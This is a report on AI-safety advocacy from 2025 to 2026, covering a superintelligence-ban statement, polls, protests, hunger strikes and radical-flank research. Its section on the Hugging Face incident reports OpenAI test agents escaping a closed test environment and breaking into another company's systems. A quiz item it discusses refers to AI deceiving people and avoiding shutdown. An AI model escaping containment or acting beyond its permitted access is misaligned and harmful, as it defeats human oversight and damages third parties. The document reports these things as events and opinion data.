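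The text doesn't say who would impose the prohibition or judge whether the conditions have been met, and it doesn't quantify "broad" or "strong". Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, so a strict reading of "consensus" could keep the ban in place for a very long time. A looser reading could let a government declare the condition met after hearing from a sympathetic panel. A legislator would have to settle these questions, but the institute wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that others know it. A politician who privately favours a ban may speak up only after learning that others do too.

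The institute gathered signatories from very different backgrounds. Those from the American right included Steve Bannon, whom Fortune (2025) described as a Trump ally and strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Hardin also named Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The AI researchers Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did celebrities including Prince Harry, Meghan and the musician will.i.am. The five "Nobel laureates" seem to include Beatrice Fihn, although the peace prize went to the campaign against nuclear weapons that she led. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign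 an open letter about AI safety.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the center's sentence in 2023, did not sign this one. Signing would have committed them to opposing something their companies were trying to build, or at least preparing for.

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. By July 2026 its page listed 71,390, including 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. That was more than twice as many as the 2023 pause letter attracted. Because a petition records only supporters, the total doesn't show whether they are a tiny minority or the most active part of a majority.

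### The poll released with the statement

The institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. The polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% who opposed developing "superhuman AI" for now into 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The 34% hold a view close to the statement's first condition for ending the ban, while the 30% want a stricter, permanent ban.

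Another 16% gave answers that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, and a further 16% were "bought in". The Future of Life Institute claims that only 5% support the status quo. According to its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these are the people in the bought-in group who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The rest of that group wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of what was happening. If they are counted too, support for the status quo was 16%, which is still low but about three times the institute's figure.

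Before asking about policy, the pollster Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to respondents and asked them to rate its benefits and risks. The description mentioned both sides of the controversy, but it also said that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow human-level systems within months or even weeks. Respondents had just considered that and the possible extinction of humanity, so they may have answered the policy questions more cautiously than they would have without this introduction.

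Respondents also rated several approaches separately. An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe had 64% support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73%. Some respondents must have supported conflicting approaches. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least 4% supported both.

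Bryson Gillette found that people who scored higher on a quiz about current AI capabilities were more cautious about AI. In the highest-scoring group, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% in the lowest. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this are likely to be more worried, so part of the pattern comes from how the firm measured knowledge. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced, or who used AI every day, were more open to unrestricted development.

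Extinction did better here than in the Seismic Foundation's message test, where it came last. Sixty-six percent of respondents called it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, tying for the highest score among six risks, which ranged from 61% to 66%. But respondents rated each risk separately rather than choosing between them.

### Support for a ban before the campaign

Americans already supported bans two years earlier, when few politicians were proposing them. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds, surveyed 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. Respondents rated three statements quoted by Bullock and colleagues from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the percentages.

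| Statement | Agreed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | 63% | 4.66 |
| Support for a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans" | 64% | 4.64 |
| "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" | 70% | 4.82 |

Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, explain that the percentages include people who only "somewhat" agreed and leave out those with no opinion. If a fifth of the sample had no opinion on the first statement, the 63% who agreed would be about half of the full sample. The average ratings are also less than a point above the middle of the scale, so majority support for this drastic policy is lukewarm.

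The same survey shows how much people's tendency to agree with statements can affect the results. Among those with an opinion, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. If everyone had answered consistently, the second figure would have been about 29%. Averaging the two versions gives roughly 67% support, so the first figure may be about four points too high. The institute didn't ask a reversed question about bans, but a similar correction would still leave a majority in favor of a ban.

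Conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans, which makes Bannon's and Beck's signatures less surprising. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Bullock and colleagues controlled for how risky people thought AI was.

These surveys can't show whether the 2025 campaign changed opinion. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% supported a ban on sentient AI in late 2024, but that was still before the campaign, and a sentient system needn't be smarter than a human. Among people recruited through the website Prolific, the figure was 57%. Many advocates test their messages on Prolific, and the nine-point gap suggests that their results may misestimate public support.

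### What governments did

The campaign's most visible link to government is through former officials. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council, endorsed the book and signed the statement. Rice, Mullen and Robinson had also left office by the time they signed, so they could make a ban look respectable but had no power to introduce it.

Two bills to ban superintelligence followed in September 2026, but it is hard to trace either to these appeals. In Britain, ControlAI drafted Alex Sobel's bill, and it had begun approaching lawmakers a year before the book came out. In the US, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, whereas the statement's signatories called for one that could be lifted. The book and the statement may have made a ban easier to propose by showing that it had prominent supporters on both left and right. The employees' letter and the OpenAI attack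 of that summer may also have made it easier. The evidence that the book or the statement influenced the bills would be stronger if a legislator had named the book as the reason for a vote, or if a bill had adopted the statement's two conditions.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companion apps, a separate issue from superintelligence. They would train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting such harm.

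## Protests and hunger strikes

More than 71,000 people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but no protest against the AI companies seems to have drawn more than about 500. The protests began in 2023, and within a year or so their organisers had split over whether to break the law.

### PauseAI's legal demonstrations

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, initially called for a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4. *Go Mobilize*, an early study of what AI protesters could learn from campaigns against genetically modified crops, describes PauseAI's demonstrations as among the first over catastrophic AI risk.

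In May 2024, a week before governments met in Seoul to discuss AI, PauseAI held protests in thirteen countries, according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). The protests were small. *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (ReadWrite, 2024) reported about 20 people at the London protest, outside the government's science department. A journalist at the New York protest wrote that most passers-by ignored it, and that the most common objection was that disaster was inevitable.

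Some PauseAI members had discussed sit-ins, but the leaders ruled them out for the time being. One leader wanted PauseAI to be "the moderate base" for other organisations in the field. The group says it has had only about $600,000 since 2023 and now has an organised presence in more than 15 countries.

### Stop AI's blockades

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). In 2024 the two men launched Stop AI, which demands that the US government shut down OpenAI, close every other company building artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level) and ban the technology permanently, according to the group's description in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*.

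On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but they refused (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. She argued necessity, meaning that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm, and Stuart Russell testified for her. The jury convicted her of four misdemeanours. Jurors could have reached that verdict whatever they thought about AI, because a necessity defence normally fails if the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative, and the police had offered her one.

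The judge dismissed one of the four charges on free speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* describes the group as struggling to gain traction in San Francisco, with scattered press coverage, mostly of its most dramatic actions. Her jailing in August 2026 was one of these. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quoted an AI safety researcher who thought she might be remembered as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Stop AI has begun demonstrating at City Hall because Kaufmyn thinks it is up to legislators to stop the companies.

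### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard (2025), he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and work to repair the harm already done. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him, and told Dazed (2025) that London was quicker to reach than San Francisco.

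Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. According to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*, Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, publicly commit to releasing no new frontier models if the other laboratories made the same commitment. Neither company responded immediately.

A company that makes this kind of conditional promise has to change almost nothing until every rival has made it too. This answers the usual excuse that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, but it also means a company could make the promise and carry on as before. Somebody would still have to decide which laboratories count and how to check that they had stopped.

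The three hunger strikers drew coverage from news outlets in both countries, probably more than three people with placards would have. Trazzi used the attention to start a campaign called Stop the AI Race. Its single demand, a version of his request to Hassabis, is that the chief executive of every major laboratory promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do the same.

### The marches of 2026

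In February 2026, PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen. The marchers wanted different things. One musician suggested licensing AI only for legitimate uses, and others thought most of its uses were frivolous.

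Trazzi counted nearly 200 people at a San Francisco protest that March. Estimates for the next one, on 11 July, were just over 200 (Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*), about 350 (rf-news' *San Francisco*) and about 400 (Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). Police closed streets for the marchers and there were no confrontations. By then the companies hadn't replied directly to the campaign's demand, though the campaign's website cites a January interview in which Hassabis, asked about a collective pause, said "I think so". Financial Express also covered other concerns, putting layoffs in its headline and listing rents and environmental harm among the marchers' worries.

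"Hundreds" joined a later PauseAI march in London, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, so turnout has grown from a very low base. But according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, only a little over 1,000 people had, at last check, committed to a planned march on Washington inspired by Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Protesters have changed decisions about AI when the decision-makers needed something from them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes many such disputes. In 2018, Google announced that it would not renew a military AI contract after thousands of its employees objected. In October 2024, elected officials in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from the town's permitted land uses under public pressure. Google needed those employees, and the officials needed votes. Most people marching past OpenAI can't withhold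 anything the company depends on, so their best hope is probably to influence the public or politicians.

### The radical flank effect

A disruptive group could influence the public even if people dislike it. A group that holds legal marches may look reasonable next to activists who chain doors, and gain support as a result. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. In the negative version, people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. The idea dates from a 1984 study of the US civil rights movement, which found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more radical ones emerged. Historical evidence alone can't show whether the radicalism or the support for moderates came first, because activists may turn radical when they see a moderate group winning all the support.

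Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two randomized experiments. In the second and larger one, 1,656 Americans read about a climate group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins, and others that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers also varied whether the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or end all fossil fuel use within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it from 0 to 100.

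| Average rating of the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group violent |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for it | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The first experiment, with 1,116 people and two invented animal rights groups, gave a similar result. In both experiments, the moderate group's gain in support was small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about the radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time.

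In the animal rights experiment, extreme tactics cut support for the group using them by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. Extreme demands had almost no effect on support for the moderates. If the same holds for AI, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban does little to make PauseAI look reasonable, and any benefit to PauseAI would have to come from Stop AI's blockades.

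Simpson and colleagues point out that their design makes people more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. The experiments also compared the effect of a radical second group with that of a peaceful one. Nobody read about the moderate group alone, so the experiments can't show whether it would be better off without a second group.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with 485 and 455 people. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in only the first. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, found that extreme protests did not raise support for a moderate group and lowered support for policies such as a carbon tax. In two studies described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025),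 people turned against the disruptive activists but not against climate action. Researchers agree mainly that disruptive activists make themselves unpopular.

### The Just Stop Oil surveys

The best-known field evidence comes from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto its gantries. Social Change Lab knew the dates beforehand, so it had YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

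Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Social Change Lab equates this to 1.75 million people, but it also accepts that a UN climate conference held at the same time could explain the overall rise. Its stronger evidence is that support rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support (p = 0.007). Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so even if the whole link is causal, the protests added about

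$$0.21 \times 0.09 \approx 0.02$$

points to average support, a third of the 0.06-point rise.

The link may not be causal. There was no control group, and someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, yet support for those policies didn't rise with awareness of Just Stop Oil. This is a reasonable answer, but it also suggests that the protests didn't build support for the policies the protesters wanted, even if they helped Friends of the Earth. There were also weak signs of polarisation, as people who already disliked climate groups became slightly less supportive of climate policy.

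Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. The study is not a fully independent check on the earlier experiments, because Brent Simpson worked on both. Social Change Lab's founder also worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, another disruptive climate group, though the lab registered its analysis in advance.

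### Whether the effect carries over to AI

A search found no study that tested the radical flank effect on AI protest. Social Change Lab wrote in a Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no empirical research existed on mobilising people over AI. It has since run a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes. Participants read about different AI harms, and extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The trial did not compare protest tactics.

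The climate results may well not transfer to AI. A contrast effect depends on people knowing both groups and being able to tell them apart. Before the motorway protests, 87% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century. Few people are likely to know either PauseAI or Stop AI, whose names are easy to confuse, and both belonged to the coalition behind the July march. Social Change Lab itself thinks the effect probably works best in large movements where the distinction between groups is clear.

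Most people had an opinion on climate change before activists began blocking roads. Somebody who has never thought about AI risk might first hear of it through a blockade, which could make the publicity more valuable and a bad first impression more damaging. The effects of disruptive protest vary even between established causes. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests can reduce sympathy for the cause itself in the short term, although the backlash seems to fade.

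It might help Stop AI that a chain on OpenAI's door inconveniences the company rather than thousands of drivers. When Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies, and it suspects that this was partly because the public suffered less disruption.

### Disruption, threats and violence

Reichstadter defends disruption by saying that this is an emergency and people should act as if it were real. PauseAI agrees that this is an emergency but rejects lawbreaking. Some people who worry about AI don't want even lawful protests. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against trying to build a popular movement, and *Don't associate AI safety with activism* includes the complaint that many people now assume activists are harmful. Quiet briefings of lawmakers, like ControlAI's, avoid that problem.

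In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of them and "murder people", according to Fortune. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026, Sam Altman was the target of an attack. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Transformer reported that people in AI safety condemned the attack, while some members of the public who dislike AI celebrated it.

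The stone-throwing experiment doesn't show that violence helps moderates whom the public links to the attacker. Its participants read about two separate organisations, and nobody told them that the attacker had spent time in the moderate group's chat room. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to moderates to shrink, and perhaps reverse, if opponents can persuade the public that the two groups are linked. PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders, yet Fortune covered both groups in one article about the questions they faced after the attack. Threats against AI companies' offices also frighten the people who work there, many of whom signed the July letter on pacing AI.

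## The Hugging Face incident and public opinion in 2026

Many people who worry about AI have long expected that a visible accident, which they often call a "warning shot", would persuade the public where letters, books and protests had not. It would give people a real example to draw on when they try to imagine AI escaping human control.

Others doubted that this would work, because people might forget the accident before any legislature acted, or blame the company responsible and assume its competitors were safe. The history of nuclear power supports both views. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, although electricity companies had already been cancelling orders because of rising costs. When a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, Western nuclear companies could reply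 that no Western regulator would have licensed the design.

AI's nearest equivalent came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its technical report on the incident.

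### The Engagious dial tests

Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk that summer. It ran two rounds of dial tests, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. Each round included conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The July script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them, an argument that liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. While Engagious was rewriting the script, the full extent of the attack became public, so it replaced the three executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. The new script covered four subjects in this order:

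1. current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy
2. the Hugging Face incident, as an example of problems that are now emerging
3. future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself
4. six policies: government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

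This time the severe risks seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals, and many participants were horrified. Engagious had expected that starting with familiar complaints would make the script credible enough to then discuss catastrophe. It had not foreseen that the script would also need a real case of harm.

Distrust of the executives may explain part of the difference. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Believing a report of an attack also takes trust, but people can look the attack up afterwards, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a story that made it look careless.

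The August reaction also counts a little against the idea that people ignore warnings about AI to avoid thinking about death, since these participants seem to have engaged more once the danger was believable. But they had agreed to sit through the script and couldn't scroll past it, so their reaction is a poor test of whether people avoid such warnings.

Most participants hadn't heard of the incident before their session, about a month after Hugging Face disclosed it. Engagious was therefore testing the story as told in a campaign script, whereas advocates had expected an accident to reach the public through the news.

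The incident may also have done little to increase support for new rules. In July, participants already backed the six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. In August, conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly, and they still preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

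After hearing about OpenAI's failure, participants supported rules for the whole industry, so they didn't treat the attack as a problem with OpenAI alone. But the script led them to that conclusion by presenting the policies as necessary because the leading companies weren't taking safety seriously. Someone who read about the attack in a newspaper might still blame one careless company.

### Other explanations for the change

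Engagious calls the persuasive effect "sizable" but doesn't give a figure for it or say how many people took part. A focus group usually has at most about a dozen members, so one or two confident speakers can change the mood of the whole session.

Engagious also did not assign people at random to hear from the executives or about the incident. It compared groups that met in July with groups that met two or three weeks later, in August. The August participants may have been easier to persuade, and there had also been a few more weeks of news about AI by then.

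Engagious also dropped the script's claim that AI is making people dumber, because users didn't think it was happening to them, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. The new argument was much better received, but slightly more so by liberals, so it seems unlikely to explain why conservatives changed.

Another revision, which is harder to dismiss, was that the August script acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction or Hollywood. Participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. When a speaker admits that an idea sounds far-fetched, sceptical listeners may be less inclined to raise that objection, and this alone could have made the rest of the script more believable.

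Participants also heard a script from the other side, and found many of its promises about health, food and the economy hard to believe. The arguments Engagious lists from it are about AI's benefits. A company defending itself would probably talk about the incident instead, saying it happened during a test, engineers had fixed the fault and the damage was limited. The AI Impacts polls suggested that counterarguments can cancel out the effect of a warning, so the incident might persuade fewer people once opponents have answered it.

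An experiment could settle most of this fairly cheaply. Researchers would give everyone the August script, but a random half would hear the executives' warnings in place of the incident. They would need about 400 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share who find catastrophe plausible. They would need about four times as many people to show that the incident's advantage was 10 points larger among conservatives than among liberals.

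### Opinion before and after July

If the incident alone had changed many minds, national polls should show it. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of adults thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

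Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he mainly worried about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator* but said he could do nothing to control AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

Labow gives no earlier result for the question about speed, but other pollsters asked similar questions before July. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News survey in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. In May the figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In Pew's June survey it was 63%, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly*. The September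 figure is in the middle of these earlier ones, so a large change is unlikely, though differences in wording could hide a shift of a few points.

Quinnipiac provides a better comparison because it asked the same question on both sides of the incident. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed from March. EconoTimes gives the September sample as 1,202 adults. If the March sample was about the same size, the two results could differ through chance alone by up to roughly

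$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{1202}} \approx 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points, and somewhat more after weighting.

These polls don't contradict the dial tests, because an incident can be very persuasive to those who hear about it and still have little effect on national opinion if few people do. Suppose a quarter of adults had heard about the attack by September, and hearing about it raised the share of them who thought AI was moving too fast by 12 points. The national figure would then rise by only 0.25 × 12 = 3 points, which a pair of polls could easily miss.

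Some measures did worsen in 2026, but before the incident. In Gallup (2026)'s annual survey with Bentley University, the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39%. Gallup published that result in late July, and in earlier years it had interviewed people in May, so most or all of the rise probably came before the attack. A campaigner who compared 2025 with the autumn of 2026 could mistakenly credit the incident with this earlier change. In March, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was moving faster than they had expected.

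Over a longer period, Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in summer 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the statement on extinction, but no accident comparable to the Hugging Face incident. Pew's latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, just before the attack, so its next one will help show whether the attack changed opinion.

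Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the latest figures at 61% and 44%. We can't tell from two readings three years apart how much of the liberals' rise came after July. But the conservatives' figure hardly moved, even though the August dial tests suggest that conservatives can find the danger plausible. Perhaps few of them had heard about the incident, or the politicians they trust had more influence. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Early advocates feared making AI a partisan issue. Concern about extinction now seems to be dividing along party lines, though most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast.

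By the time of the September polls, people had heard plenty of other news about AI. Company leaders had called for slower progress that month, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of public warnings. Even a clear rise in concern would have been hard to attribute to the Hugging Face incident.

More recent results suggest that people distinguish between the risk of AI hacking and the risk of AI causing human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Of those polled, 73%, including majorities of both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk reported. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans.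 The Hugging Face incident is direct evidence that AI agents can hack a company, but getting from hacking to extinction takes several more steps, some of which the August script supplied.

People also still worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same pattern.

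### AI as a voting issue

Responses to Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem show no sign that AI became a priority after July. In September, 1% of respondents named a problem in the technology category, the same as in April.

Polls taken since the start of October let people call several issues important. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) describes the largest, the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed more than 100,000 voters in the November midterms. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but far fewer called it a "crucial" factor in their vote.

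| Poll, 2026 | What people said about the issue | AI | Economy or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October (EconoTimes) | Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | 85% |
| Pew, published 8 October (Pew Research Center) | Very important to their vote | 44% | 84% |
| AP Voter Poll, October–November (Boston 25 News) | A "crucial" factor in their vote | About 25% | About 50% |

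None of these reports gives a figure for AI from before July, so a modest rise is possible. But AI was still far behind the economy after a summer and autumn of unusually alarming news. About four in ten voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

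Some of the voters who called AI important were probably thinking of local issues such as data centres rather than a rogue agent. In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, which EconoTimes also reports, 30% rated data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress.

Voters who wanted to act on a fear of AI would also have had trouble deciding which party to support. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The October ABC poll found 49% trusting neither. Its figure was probably higher because nearly two in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said they trusted both parties equally. ABC had also found about half trusting neither in April, but between April and October the Democrats went from roughly level with the Republicans to leading them 26% to 19%.

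## Careful progress as a shared goal

Voters who trust neither party on AI still agree on much of what they want from AI. About eight in ten adults in the September AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought it highly important to promote technological innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times, so at least three in ten must have wanted both.

Some advocates and AI executives argue that wanting AI's benefits is compatible with wanting to slow down, because slowing down is a way to get those benefits safely. On this view, developers, governments and the public want the same thing and only need a way to arrange it. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies took up this argument, to which they were more sympathetic than to blockades or predictions of certain death.

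### How waiting could benefit everyone

Campaigners often begin by distinguishing useful AI from superintelligence, as ControlAI did in its statement to British lawmakers. If specialised systems can provide most of the benefits of AI, the public would lose little from holding back only superintelligence.

AI executives tend to doubt that they can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and wants to get there by building more powerful general systems at a more careful pace. Executives and campaigners can therefore promise the benefits of AI while disagreeing about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

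Delay also has to achieve something. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much better subjects, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he sees for the time, including more testing and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

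Waiting has a price, however, and Amodei's own family is an example. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year worldwide. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would cost about 6 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, a year's delay would still save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than

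$$\frac{6\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.075\%$$

That threshold is low for anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%. A sceptic would reply that nobody can measure such a small change, and that companies might waste the year.

The last part of the argument is coordination. Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if neither did. In this invented example, two companies can either wait or race, and higher numbers are better:

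| | Company B waits | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose that inspectors catch a racing company with probability $p$ and that getting caught costs it $F$ points. Waiting becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once

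$$pF > 1$$

A penalty of 2 points is enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats. Without inspectors, the chance of being caught, $p$, is close to zero and even a huge penalty achieves little, which is why proposals for pacing give so much attention to verification.

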